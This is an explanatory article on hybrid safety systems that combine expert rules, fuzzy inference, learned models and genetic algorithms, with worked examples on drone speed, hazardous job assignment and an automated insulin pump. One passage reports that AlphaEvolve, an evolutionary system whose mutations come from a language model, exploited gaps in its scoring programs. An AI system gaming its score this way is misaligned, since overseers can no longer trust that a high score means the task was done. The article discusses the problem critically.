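# Hybrid symbolic and learned decision systems for safety: expert rules, fuzzy logic, machine learning and genetic algorithms combined

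## The four techniques and the ways of joining them

A hybrid decision system is a computer program with at least one part made of explicit rules and at least one derived from data or an automatic search. Engineers have built such programs to dose insulin, keep aircraft from colliding, estimate how long a jet engine will last and choose a landing site for a drone. A wrong decision in any of these jobs can injure someone, so regulators and users want grounds for trusting the program before it goes into service. Explicit rules help because people can read them. But experts find it hard to write down everything they know, and a model fitted to data is often more accurate where data are plentiful. Most hybrids are attempts to get some of the readability of rules and some of the accuracy of fitted models.

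Hybrid safety systems draw on four techniques: expert rules, fuzzy inference, learned models and genetic algorithms. Each fails in its own way when used alone.

### What each technique contributes

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions from if-then rules written by people who know the field. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, defined these programs by the large amount of specialist knowledge they apply to a problem. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had rules of this kind: if the culture came from the blood, the organism is a gram-negative anaerobic rod, and it entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.9. A doctor who has never programmed can dispute that rule. *Knowledge Engineering*, a 1984 chapter on how MYCIN's builders worked, treats this as necessary, because an expert system improves through criticism from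 people who do not know its code. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, already listed acquiring expert knowledge among the field's main technical problems. The engineer who interviews the expert knows far less about the subject, and the words an expert uses with a novice are probably too coarse for expert-level work. Even a rule that is clear by itself can have effects that its author did not foresee. MYCIN's builders had expected that a doctor could add a rule without looking at the others, but some doctors needed to see similar rules before they could put a certainty on a new one, and sometimes they needed to know how the program would use it.

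Fuzzy inference deals with another weakness of plain rules, their sharp thresholds. If "near" means closer than 20 metres, the program's behaviour changes abruptly when an obstacle moves from 20.1 metres to 19.9. A fuzzy set, which the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, is a category to which a value belongs to a degree between 0 and 1. Its membership function gives the degree for each value. A fuzzy inference system applies if-then rules to fuzzy sets and blends the rules' conclusions into one output. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (Hüllermeier, 2017) gives an example from the textile industry, in which eight rules, such as "if temperature is high and concentration is low, then colour yield is medium", describe how polyester takes up dye. The rules keep the expert's vague words almost unchanged, and a small change in the input generally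 produces a small change in the output.

The dyeing model needs only eight rules because it has three inputs. With k fuzzy sets on each of P inputs, a complete rule base needs k^P rules. In *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026) calculated that 13 engine sensors with three fuzzy sets each would require 1,594,323 rules, too many for an expert to write or for anyone to read. They reduced the total to 411 by cascading small fuzzy systems.

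A learned model is a function, often a neural network, whose parameters are fitted to data. The training procedure usually compares the model's outputs with the correct outputs recorded for the same inputs, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Experts don't have to put their knowledge into words, and the method can handle hundreds or thousands of inputs. Hüllermeier, whose own field is fuzzy systems, concedes that a purely data-driven model is often more accurate than one with expert knowledge built in when data are abundant. However, Ojha, Abraham and Snášel (2019), in *Heuristic Design of Fuzzy Inference Systems*, describe a trained network as a black box that gives no account of how it produced an output. Training also requires enough examples, and most records contain few accidents, which are the cases that matter most for safety.

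A genetic algorithm searches for good solutions by improving a population of candidates through selection, recombination and mutation. To evolve a rule base, an engineer codes each candidate as a string of rules. Two parents with four rules each might exchange their last two rules to produce two offspring, and a mutation replaces one rule with a random new one. A fitness function scores every candidate, the better ones produce the next generation, and the process repeats until the score is good enough or time runs out. Because the search needs only the scores, it can also handle yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a rule, that gradient-based methods cannot.

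That dependence on the score is also the weak point. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which a language model makes the mutations, on 67 mathematical problems. They observed a "cheating phenomenon". For example, when the scoring program tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points, the search could exploit the gaps between them. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which used the same system on three problems, reports that without a smooth, well-shaped score, the search tends to stall or exploit loopholes. AlphaEvolve rewrites programs and a classical genetic algorithm alters numbers, but both rely on scoring, which is the source of the fault in both reports. Mathematicians can check the resulting object, but when the score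 comes from a flight simulator, a loophole may stay hidden until a real flight.

### A drone's speed, worked by hand

Suppose a drone sets its speed from two measurements, the distance to the nearest obstacle and the visibility on a scale from 0 to 1. In the designer's fuzzy sets, "near" has degree 1 up to 10 metres and falls linearly to 0 at 30 metres. "Poor visibility" has degree 1 up to a visibility of 0.2 and falls to 0 at 0.8. "Far" and "good visibility" are the complements, so an obstacle that is near to degree 0.75 is far to degree 0.25.

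If an obstacle is 15 metres away and the visibility is 0.5, the distance is near to degree (30 − 15)/20 = 0.75 and the visibility is poor to degree 0.5. The firing strength of a rule is the degree to which its conditions hold, calculated here as the product of the two degrees.

| Rule | Firing strength | Conclusion | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near and poor | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0 m/s | 0 |
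| Near and good | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 2 m/s | 0.75 |
| Far and poor | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 4 m/s | 0.5 |
| Far and good | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 10 m/s | 1.25 |
| Total | 1 | | 2.5 m/s |

The drone flies at 2.5 metres per second. In general, if rule r has firing strength w_r and conclusion c_r, the output y is the weighted average

y = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

In the drone's case the denominator is always 1, because near and far add up to 1 and so do poor and good.

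As long as at least one rule fires, this formula keeps the output between the smallest and largest conclusions, here 0 to 10 metres per second, for any sensor readings. Firing strengths are never negative, and every conclusion is at least as large as the smallest one, c_min, so the numerator is at least c_min × (w₁ + … + wₙ). Dividing by the sum of the weights gives y ≥ c_min. The same argument with the largest conclusion gives y ≤ c_max. Henry and colleagues point out that, in their engine model, a limit of this kind comes from the model's construction rather than its training.

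The speed depends partly on choices that the rules do not state, such as how to calculate "and". The table multiplies the two degrees, but many designers use the smaller one instead. The firing strengths then become 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the same four rules give a speed of 3.0 metres per second. Hüllermeier lists the choice of this operator among the many settings of a fuzzy system, and adds that these settings interact in ways that make the system hard to tune.

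Designers also choose the form of a rule's conclusion. In a Mamdani rule, the conclusion is a fuzzy set, such as "slow", and the program must convert the combined fuzzy result into a number, a step called defuzzification. In a Takagi–Sugeno rule, the kind the drone uses, the conclusion is a number or a formula in the inputs, and the weighted average gives the output directly. If the conclusions are formulas, their values change with the inputs, and so does the range that contains the output.

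In the example, the drone keeps flying even though the rule for a near obstacle in poor visibility has the conclusion "stop" and no rule fires more strongly. The formula averages the rules' conclusions, so a conclusion of 0 can only lower the result. The drone stops only if every other rule has a firing strength of exactly 0, which requires an obstacle within 10 metres and a visibility of 0.2 or less. With visibility at 0.5 and the obstacle 1 metre away, the formula still gives a speed of 1 metre per second.

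Early work on robot navigation encountered this problem. Yen and Pfluger (1992), in *A Fuzzy Logic Based Robot Navigation System*, simulated a robot with five to ten range sensors. The nearer an obstacle was to a sensor, the more strongly the program disallowed the directions around that sensor. It then combined the allowed directions with the direction the path called for. Taking the usual weighted average of the result could produce a heading that was not both strongly desired and allowed. Saffiotti (1997), in *The uses of fuzzy logic in autonomous robot navigation*, explains that this can make a robot go straight ahead when it could pass an obstacle on the left or right.

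Yen and Pfluger's remedy was to average only over the largest connected region of good directions. *A fuzzy logic approach to command arbitration for an autonomous mobile robot* (Pfluger, 1993) describes the handling of prohibitions as a general limitation of the defuzzification methods then in use. Other groups in Saffiotti's review asked the designer to rule out two-peaked outputs in advance, or to state which behaviour dominates in a conflict. A cruder scheme executes one behaviour's command and ignores the rest. Saffiotti objects that this discards information, since an obstacle-avoidance routine on its own may swerve left when the path leads right. That objection is fair when the choice is between two acceptable manoeuvres, but it doesn't apply to a stop command, which allows no compromise. A better average would not help the drone either, because any average that gives some weight to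 a positive speed is itself positive. The veto therefore has to be a separate check, outside the blend, that sets the speed to 0 regardless of what the rules produced.

The example also shows that a readable rule can be unsafe. Suppose a genetic algorithm tunes the rules' conclusions using a score that rewards short flights, and it raises the speed for a near obstacle in good visibility from 2 to 6 metres per second. At 15 metres and visibility 0.5, the drone now flies at 4.0 metres per second. The new rule, "if the obstacle is near and visibility is good, fly at 6 metres per second", is as easy to read as the old one, and the output range is still 0 to 10. To see the danger, a reader has to know how quickly the drone can stop. If it slows by 3 metres per second each second, it needs about 0.7 metres to stop from 2 metres per second and 6 metres to stop from 6 metres per second.

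A search that may also move the membership functions can do worse. If "near" now falls from 1 at 2 metres to 0 at 8 metres, and the original conclusions are restored, an obstacle at 15 metres is entirely "far" and the speed at visibility 0.5 is 7 metres per second. Yet every rule still reads exactly as the designer wrote it. This is the core of what Hüllermeier calls the "myth of interpretability". A tuning procedure shapes fuzzy sets to make accurate predictions on one sample of data, outliers included, and nothing in it keeps a set close to what people mean by its label. He also observes that the expert changes from producer of the model to consumer. He offers no experiment and grants that interpretability is hard to measure, but the drone example supports his argument, at least for tuning without limits.

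### Four ways of joining the parts

In the simplest kind of hybrid, the output of one part is the input to another. A neural network might estimate the distance to an obstacle from a camera image and pass the number to the four speed rules. Nobody can write rules for estimating distance from an image, so the network does that, and people can still read the rules that make the decision. But the network's errors are passed on to the rules. If the network reports that an obstacle 15 metres away is 40 metres away, the rules correctly compute a speed of 7 metres per second from the wrong distance. A network's prediction can also be an input to a formula that scores options on several criteria, and one fuzzy system's output can be an input to another, as in the engine model with its 411 rules.

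A second way is tuning, in which people write the rules and an algorithm sets the numbers in them. Ojha and colleagues describe four schemes that Carse and colleagues compared in 1996. The algorithm can adjust the membership functions while the rules stay fixed, adjust the rules while the membership functions stay fixed, adjust both in stages, or adjust both at once. Carse's group concluded that complex problems need both kinds of adjustment, which is a problem for anyone who wants the labels to keep their meaning. As a partial safeguard, a designer can give every number an interval that the search may not leave. Ojha and colleagues consider this necessary when the algorithm works on real-valued parameters. If the drone's designer had limited the speed for a near obstacle in good visibility to between 1 and 3 metres per second, the search could not have reached 6.

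Gradient descent, which follows the slope of the error downhill, can also do the tuning. The best-known method is ANFIS (Jang, 1993), which builds a system from human if-then rules and recorded pairs of inputs and outputs. ANFIS lays out a Takagi–Sugeno system as a network of five layers. The first computes the membership degrees, the second multiplies them into firing strengths, the third divides each strength by their sum, the fourth multiplies the results by the rules' conclusions, and the fifth adds everything up. These are the same steps as in the drone table. Laid out this way, the system can learn as a neural network does. Gradient descent shifts the membership functions, and the method of least squares finds the best conclusions. Given the recorded speeds of a good pilot, ANFIS would adjust the drone's numbers until the formula reproduced those speeds. It is debatable whether the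 result is still a rule base in any useful sense. Hüllermeier notes that some common fuzzy systems are formally almost the same as a standard type of neural network. He does see a real benefit when experts fix the rules and data only calibrate them, because the experts' structure helps the algorithm learn faster and keeps it from fitting noise. If the experts were wrong, the same structure prevents the algorithm from finding the best model.

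Rules can also guard a learned model by checking each action the model proposes and overriding it if necessary. For the drone, a network could propose any speed as long as a rule capped the speed at one from which the drone could stop within the measured distance. The guard can be much simpler than the model because it only has to recognise an unacceptable speed, not find the best one. If a check fails, the system may hand over to a fallback, a simpler and trusted decision procedure. Saffiotti describes a similar early arrangement, by Berenji and colleagues, for balancing a pole on a moving cart. Rules for keeping the pole upright had priority, and rules for moving the cart to its destination applied only once the pole was nearly balanced. Both sets were fuzzy rules, but the order of precedence works the same way when the subordinate part is a network. However, a guard can act only on what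 its sensors measure, and one that is too strict will leave most of the flying to the fallback.

The last way is replacement, in which a learned model takes the place of an explicit one that is too large or too slow for the hardware. For example, the drone might have a table of approved speeds for 1,000 distances and 100 levels of visibility, which makes 100,000 entries. A small network trained on the table might need a few hundred numbers. An inspector could look up any entry in the table, but the network only approximates the entries and may be inaccurate in places. Engineers can still use the table as a reference to check how far the network's speeds differ from the approved ones.

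A single system can combine several of these arrangements. For example, a neural network can supply the inputs to a set of tuned rules, and a guard can check the rules' output. It helps to know which arrangements a system uses, because they fail in different places.

### Transparency, verification and bounds

The questions to ask of any hybrid system are whether a person can read how it reached a decision, whether anyone can prove that it has a given property, and what keeps its decisions within safe limits.

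A decision is transparent to the degree that a person can follow, from input to output, why it was made. The drone's 2.5 metres per second is quite transparent, since anyone with the table can retrace it. After the genetic algorithm has run, the arithmetic is just as easy to follow, but the only reason for the 6 is that it raised a score. Henry and colleagues adopt a distinction from earlier work between how simple a rule base is (few rules over few variables) and how meaningful it is (variables that stand for something), and counting rules measures only the first.

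Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every permitted input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The drone example is simple enough for proofs by hand. One property is that the speed never exceeds 2 metres per second when an obstacle is within 10 metres. At such distances "near" has degree 1 and "far" has degree 0, so two of the four rules have no effect, and the speed is 2 × (1 − p), where p is the degree of poor visibility. This is never more than 2, so the property holds. A single counterexample, an input for which a property fails, disproves the claim that the drone always stops within 10 metres of an obstacle. At 5 metres and visibility 0.5, its speed is 1 metre per second.

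The first of these proofs fails after the genetic algorithm has changed the 2 to a 6, because at 5 metres and visibility 0.8 the drone now flies at 6 metres per second. Verification can therefore catch a change that leaves the rule just as readable, provided that somebody thought to state the property. For larger systems, software has to do the searching. Even a complete proof covers only the program. Proving that the speed stays under 2 metres per second does not prove that the drone avoids the obstacle, which also depends on wind, brakes and the accuracy of the sensors. Saffiotti wrote in 1997 that a fuzzy controller designed without a mathematical model of the thing it controls comes with no guarantee of the desired behaviour beyond testing. Stability proofs existed, but they required such a model.

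A bound is a limit that the output cannot cross. Either it follows from the form of the system, as the range of 0 to 10 metres per second follows from the weighted average, or a separate check imposes it, as with the cap based on stopping distance. A bound that follows from the form needs no extra parts, but it can be too loose to protect anyone, since this range allows 10 metres per second even beside a wall. The search can also change it. If the genetic algorithm may alter every conclusion and raises the 10 to 15, the formula guarantees a speed between 0 and 15. A separate check stays as designed as long as the search has no access to it.

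## Assigning hazardous jobs: a neural network, an evolutionary search and a ranking method

Small manufacturers often give their most dangerous machines to their most experienced workers. Lazzerini and Pistolesi argue in *An Integrated Optimization System for Safe Job Assignment* that this can backfire, because experienced people tend to overestimate their control over a machine and so perceive less risk. Their system, built at the University of Pisa, tries to place cautious people in hazardous jobs at little extra cost. Neural networks estimate how safely each worker would do each task, a genetic algorithm searches for good assignments, and a ranking method chooses one based on the managers' priorities.

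### Estimating caution from a questionnaire

The networks' inputs come from a web questionnaire. Some questions cover what the researchers call human factors, such as age, anxiety and past accidents. Others cover the precautions the worker takes, or would take, against each risk of each task. For cuts, the options include switching on the machine's safety devices, wearing a gauntlet, switching the machine off before fixing a fault, and doing nothing in particular. A risk-assessment expert rates the effectiveness of every precaution as low, medium or high, and the networks receive the number of precautions the worker chose at each level.

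Some of the networks compute how well a worker perceives a task's risks and others compute the worker's caution, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The safety level of worker j on task i is a weighted average of the two,

safety_ij = ω_H × perception_ij + ω_B × caution_ij,

with weights that an expert chooses and that add up to 1.

Lazzerini and Pistolesi (2014), in *Classifying Workers into Risk Sensibility Profiles*, trained a similar network for just two tasks. Cococcioni, Lazzerini and Pistolesi, in *A Semi-Supervised Learning-Aided Evolutionary Approach to Occupational Safety Improvement*, extended the method to 20 tasks, using 140 questionnaires from shoe workers. They first trained the perception network and the caution network separately on labelled examples. They then used each network to label examples for the other, assuming that someone who perceives a task's risks as high will also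 be highly cautious. Finally, they used a genetic search to adjust both networks, reducing their errors and increasing their agreement.

The pair of networks that the researchers selected put 130 of the 140 workers in the right class (low, medium or high). The researchers rejected the pair that agreed most closely because its two networks tended to misclassify the same people. The paper describes no test on workers whom the networks had not seen in training, and it doesn't identify who decided which class was right. The result therefore shows how well the networks fit these workers, but is weak evidence of how well they would classify new applicants. The assumption behind the training is also open to doubt, since a worker can know that a blade is dangerous and still leave the gloves off to save time.

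The networks do not show a manager why a worker's level is low. *Multiobjective Personnel Assignment Exploiting Workers' Sensitivity to Risk*, a sister paper by Lazzerini and Pistolesi, replaces them with a formula. Each precaution has a weight for its effectiveness, and a worker's caution towards a risk is the total weight of the precautions they take divided by the total weight of those available. If three precautions have weights 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, a worker who takes only the first two scores 1.4/2.3 = 0.61. Anyone who disputes that figure can see which precaution is missing and what weights the expert chose, though those weights may be wrong.

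### Searching by Pareto dominance

The genetic algorithm minimises cost, which consists of wages and training, and maximises expertise and safety. A worker's experience for a task is an expert's rating of the worker's ability, from 0 to 1, multiplied by the share of their working life spent on that task or similar ones. Someone with ability 0.9 who has spent 5 of 20 working years at a press scores 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The system also sets a minimum experience for the most hazardous tasks, but no corresponding minimum for caution.

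Twenty workers can fill twenty jobs in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, and usually no single assignment is best on safety, cost and expertise. Suppose each assignment has a score from 0 to 1 on these three objectives, in that order, where 1 is best, so a cost score of 1 means the cheapest. Option A scores (0.3, 1.0, 1.0) and option B scores (0.9, 0.3, 0.4). One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A dominates an option with scores (0.2, 0.9, 0.8), so nobody has a reason to choose that option. A and B do not dominate each other, because A scores higher on cost and expertise while B scores higher on safety. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

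The search algorithm, NSGA-II, ranks candidates by dominance, so it needs no weights. Djartov (2025) explains the sorting in *Interpretable AI-Enhanced Multi-Criteria Decision-Making for Time-Critical Emergency Applications*. The algorithm counts how many others dominate each candidate, and those with a count of zero form the first front. It then sets that front aside, lowers the counts of the candidates its members dominated, and puts those that now have a count of zero in the second front. It repeats this until every candidate is in a front.

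In the Pisa system, a candidate assignment is a list with one worker for each task. Crossover exchanges sections of two lists and repairs any duplicates so that nobody has two jobs, and mutation swaps two workers. In each round, NSGA-II pools parents and offspring, sorts them into fronts and keeps the better half. When only part of a front fits, it selects candidates with few close neighbours first, which keeps the remaining options varied. For the hiring problem described below, the population had 300 candidate assignments and the search ran for up to 1,000 rounds. The result approximates the Pareto front, so better assignments may exist.

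The search also depends on the formula for the safety of a whole assignment. As published, it is

SAFETY = −√[(s_1 − s_max)² + (s_2 − s_max)² + … + (s_n − s_max)²],

where s_i is the safety level of the worker on task i and s_max is the highest level among the workers chosen. This measures how even the levels are, not how high. Ten workers who all have a level of 0.2 get 0, the best possible value. Nine workers at 0.8 and one at 0.9 get −0.3. An evolutionary search could exploit exactly this sort of loophole. The formula also leaves out how hazardous each task is, so caution in packing boxes counts as much as caution at a blade. The sister paper brings the hazard in by multiplying the caution towards each risk by the seriousness of that risk.

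### Choosing one assignment

Someone still has to pick a point on the Pareto front. The Pisa system derives the managers' priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP). The managers compare the objectives two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally preferred) to 9 (extremely preferred). Suppose they rate safety over cost at 2, cost over expertise at 2, and safety over expertise at 3. These ratings go into a matrix P, with reciprocals for the reverse comparisons. The weights w are the solution of Pw = λw for the largest λ, scaled to add to 1. The weights are then 0.54 for safety, 0.30 for cost and 0.16 for expertise.

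The three judgements conflict slightly, because two of them together imply that safety is 2 × 2 = 4 times as important as expertise, but the managers judged it three times as important. AHP measures the conflict with the consistency index (λ − n)/(n − 1), where n is the number of objectives and λ equals n if the judgements are perfectly consistent. Here λ is 3.009, so the index is 0.0046. Dividing this by the average index of randomly filled tables, about 0.58 for three objectives, gives a ratio of 0.008, which is below AHP's limit of 0.1. If the managers had preferred safety to cost, cost to expertise and expertise to safety, each by 3, the ratio would have been about 1.15 and they would have had to start again. The check detects only contradictions, so managers who consistently put cost far above safety would still pass it.

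Once the weights are set, the obvious method is a weighted sum. If safety has weight 0.5, cost 0.3 and expertise 0.2, option A scores 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.65 and option B scores 0.45 + 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.62. Option A wins despite scoring only 0.3 on safety, the criterion with the largest weight. This effect, where a good score on one criterion makes up for a bad score on another, is called compensation.

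The Pisa system uses another method, TOPSIS, which ranks options by how close they are to an ideal point and how far they are from a worst point. It divides each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores on that criterion, then multiplies the result by the criterion's weight. The ideal point combines the best value on each criterion, and the worst point the worst values. If d⁺ is an option's distance from the ideal point and d⁻ its distance from the worst, its closeness is d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻), and the option with the highest closeness ranks first.

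For A and B, TOPSIS reverses the result, with a closeness of 0.58 for B and 0.42 for A. A falls short of the ideal only in safety, by 0.32, while B falls short by 0.20 in cost and 0.11 in expertise. A straight-line distance combines B's two shortfalls into 0.23, so one large gap counts for more than two smaller ones. TOPSIS therefore penalizes a large gap more than the weighted sum does, but a strength in one criterion can still offset a weakness in another. In one of the two factories that tried the system, the weights derived from the managers' answers were 0.4 for safety, 0.35 for cost and 0.25 for expertise. With those weights, A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.48.

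A floor on the safety score rules this out. If options scoring below 0.5 are excluded from the ranking, A drops out whatever it costs, and B wins. The drawback is that the cutoff is sharp and someone has to justify the number. The floor also has to apply to each worker on each hazardous task, as the Pisa system's minimum experience does, because nine careful workers can make up for a reckless one in a total. A person can then easily check an assignment by going through its twenty pairs one by one. If no assignment passes, the managers learn that they need more training, better guards or different recruits, which they would not have seen from a score.

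Strict priority goes further by comparing safety first and using cost only to break ties, so it also chooses B. However, it would accept any increase in cost for a safety gain of 0.001, which is meaningless when the estimates are this rough. Floors can be combined with scores. Djartov, who studied how pilots choose a diversion airport in an emergency, put expert knowledge into scoring functions with both hard and soft constraints. For job assignment, the most defensible combination seems to be a floor on caution for each hazardous task, followed by a ranking of the options that meet it.

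### When a losing option changes the winner

Critics of AHP object to rank reversal, in which adding or removing one option changes the order of the others. Lazzerini and Pistolesi reply that they use AHP only to weigh the objectives, not to rank the assignments. This is a fair answer for AHP, because the list of objectives stays the same. But TOPSIS does rank the assignments, and its scaling and two reference points depend on which options are present, so rank reversal can still occur there.

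Suppose the search finds a third option, C, which scores 1.0 for safety, the best possible, and 0 for cost and expertise, the worst. With the original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the closeness becomes 0.57 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.43 for C. C ranks last, but adding it changes the choice from B, with a safety score of 0.9, to A, with 0.3.

| Method | Choice between A and B | Choice after adding C |
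|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A | A |
| TOPSIS | B | A |
| TOPSIS with fixed reference points | B | B |
| Safety floor of 0.5, then weighted sum | B | B |
| Strict priority for safety | B | C |

This could happen in practice, because NSGA-II starts from random populations and two runs can produce different sets of options for TOPSIS to rank. The reversal does not make sense for caution at a press, because discovering C does not make A's workers more careful. It would make sense for scores that have meaning only relative to one another, where 0.9 is less impressive once 1.0 turns out to be possible. The remedy is to leave the scores unscaled and fix the ideal at 1 and the worst at 0 on every criterion, whatever options turn up. B then scores 0.65 and A 0.53, with or without C.

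### What the factory tests measured

Lazzerini and Pistolesi tried the system in two shoe companies. One had 100 candidates for 10 jobs, and the weights based on its managers' answers were 0.45 for expertise, 0.35 for safety and 0.2 for cost. The other wanted to redistribute 20 employees and had the weights already mentioned, with safety at 0.4. At both companies, the researchers compared the system's assignment with the managers' own.

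| Assignment | Cost (euros) | Expertise | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, managers' plan | 25,400 | 8.91 | 5.26 |
| Hiring, system's plan | 27,780 | 8.59 | 9.92 |
| Redistribution, existing jobs | 69,580 | 15.13 | 8.34 |
| Redistribution, system's plan | 75,200 | 13.77 | 16.51 |

In the hiring case, safety rose by 89%, while cost rose by 9% and expertise fell by 4%. The paper's conclusion states that safety more than doubled with no reduction in expertise, but its own figures contradict both claims. In the other factory, safety rose by 98% after only eight people changed jobs. Cost rose by 8%, mostly for retraining, and expertise fell by 9%.

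The individual assignments are easier to judge than the totals. For a sanding job, the managers had chosen a candidate with more than five years' experience and a safety level of 0.26. The system selected one with under three years' experience and a level of 0.84. In the second factory, it replaced two men who had each worked on the milling machines for more than five years. One had recently lost a finger, and the other reported repairing the machine himself and working without gloves to save time. Their safety levels were 0.22 and 0.16, while the two packers who replaced them had levels of 2.9 and 2.5 for milling.

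The comparison behind these moves is uneven, although the moves look sensible. The millers described what they did at the machine, while the packers described what they would do there. In the hiring case, successful candidates went through a trial period with simulated tasks, and the company rejected anyone whose behaviour didn't match their questionnaire answers. The paper mentions no such check for existing employees. One of the new millers had never done the job. Unless some earlier work counted as similar, that worker's experience score was zero, and any positive minimum for milling should have blocked the move. The paper does not report the minimums.

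The scale of the safety figures is also a problem. A weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be 2.9, and the published formula for a whole assignment can never give a positive result, yet the reported total is 9.92. The totals look like plain sums of the individual levels, although the paper doesn't say so. If they are, two recruits whom the system assigned to packing boxes contribute 6.01 of the 9.92 points, and the worst risk listed for that job is temporary pain from bad posture. Both had levels of about 0.2 to 0.3 for cutting soles, the job the managers had planned for them. Moving them away from the blades may well have been wise, but most of the score would then come from a job with little risk.

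More fundamentally, the test used the measure that the system was built to maximise, which the managers had never tried to maximise. A higher score shows that the search works, but whether it also means fewer injuries depends on the questionnaire and the networks. Lazzerini and Pistolesi acknowledge that they could not study accidents, mainly because privacy law made the data hard to collect. A single small firm would hardly have enough accidents to settle the question anyway. With about one a year, it would need several decades of records before the change, and as many after it, to show reliably that the rate had halved, so a convincing trial would have to pool data from many factories.

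Related tests by the same group were also small. Lazzerini and Pistolesi applied the formula-based version to one hiring problem and three redistributions, and reported gains in their own measure of carefulness. In *Artificial bee colony optimization to reallocate personnel to tasks improving workplace safety*, they replaced NSGA-II with a search modelled on foraging bees and tested it in firms with 11 and 25 employees.

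The wider literature is hard to assess on this point. Mitrakas, Xanthopoulos and Koulouriotis (2025), in *Techniques and Models for Addressing Occupational Risk*, reviewed forty years of research and found 296 relevant articles, of which 163 used fuzzy logic, 81 neural networks, 25 other machine learning and 20 genetic algorithms. They counted only seven as hybrids, which is probably too few, since they listed the Pisa system under neural networks. They sorted the articles by technique, type of model and field of use, but did not count how many tested their models against accidents and how many relied on expert opinion or other models. The nearest figure comes from their summary of an earlier review of 124 articles on machine learning in risk assessment. Only 20% of those articles built their models from real data, and more than 70% drew theoretical conclusions from historical data.

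One of the most cited studies in the review trained neural networks on 30,358 police-reported road accidents to predict injury severity. Testing a model against accident records shows how well it reproduces them, but a factory manager needs to know whether acting on its advice prevents injuries. Mitrakas and colleagues attribute the popularity of fuzzy logic mainly to the shortage of accident databases, since experts can write fuzzy rules without any data. However, the shortage also makes it difficult to check whether the rules are right.

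## An insulin pump that uses clinicians' rules

Automatic insulin dosing is easier to check than job assignment, because a sensor under the patient's skin records its effect on glucose every few minutes. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too much insulin can soon lower glucose enough to cause a coma or brain damage. If they take too little, glucose stays high and over the years damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and blood vessels. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (Edris, Mohamad and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial from more than thirty years ago in which intensive treatment prevented much of the long-term damage but caused more episodes of severely low glucose.

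A pump delivers insulin as a slow, steady flow (the basal rate) and as larger single doses (boluses) for meals or for correcting high glucose. In an automated system, a program reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the pump, often every five minutes. Delays make this difficult. The sensor measures the fluid between cells, where glucose changes later than in the blood. Injected insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to reach its peak, according to Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*. If the program gives too much insulin, it can stop the flow but can't remove what it has already delivered.

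International guidelines recommend that glucose be between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 70% of the day and below 70 mg/dL for less than 4%. Trials report these percentages as time in range and time below range.

### Doctors' rules and a dosing formula

Doctors and engineers at Schneider Children's Medical Center in Israel developed MD-Logic, which sets insulin doses using fuzzy rules that imitate a diabetes specialist. Most automated pumps calculate doses from equations instead. The MD-Logic rules use four inputs: the current glucose level, its recent trend, the predicted level and the predicted trend (Atlas, Nimri and colleagues, 2010, *MD-Logic Artificial Pancreas System*). The team worded the rules with the hospital's medical staff.

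The team's patent application, *Method and System for Automatic Monitoring of Diabetes Related Treatments* (2010), describes fuzzy sets with names such as "normal" (90 to 140 mg/dL), "normal high" (140 to 170) and "high" (170 to 250). Under one rule, if glucose is normal and about to fall, the pump cuts the basal rate by 60%. The system has 96 rules for periods of rest and 130 for meals. Their blended output is a percentage change in the patient's usual basal rate and a percentage of a calculated bolus, rather than a dose itself.

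A second module, which is ordinary arithmetic, turns the percentage into units of insulin:

bolus = percentage × (glucose − target) / correction factor − active insulin.

The correction factor is how much one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose, and active insulin is insulin still working from earlier doses. In the patent's example, the sensor reads 190 mg/dL at 15:31. Glucose has been steady for 20 minutes, and the program predicts 179 half an hour later. The rules recommend 73% of the calculated bolus and a 79% increase in the basal rate. With a target of 110 and a correction factor of 50, the full correction is (190 − 110)/50 = 1.6 units. Taking 73% of this gives 1.17 units, which the patent rounds down to 1.1. Because the pump is giving a bolus, the second module keeps the basal rate at 0.9 units an hour instead of raising it as recommended.

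Five minutes after the first dose, the sensor reading will hardly have changed, because the insulin has not started to work. Subtracting active insulin brings the second dose close to zero. Without the subtraction, the program would give another 1.1 units every five minutes. After an hour the patient would have received about 13 units, enough to lower glucose by 660 mg/dL, which would be fatal without treatment.

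One of the 96 rules withholds the bolus when glucose is low. Other rules could weaken its effect, as they did with the drone's stop command, but the second module's formula prevents this. When the reading is at or below the target, (glucose − target) is zero or negative, and the module replaces any negative bolus with zero. This is a small formal proof that at rest the pump never gives a bolus on a reading at or below the target, whatever the rules contain.

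The proof covers only boluses, and the rules can still double the basal rate. Doubling a rate of 0.9 units an hour would add 0.9 units over an hour. The proof also applies to the sensor reading rather than the actual blood glucose level. If the sensor shows 190 when the true level is 110, the bolus of 1.1 units will bring the patient down to about 55.

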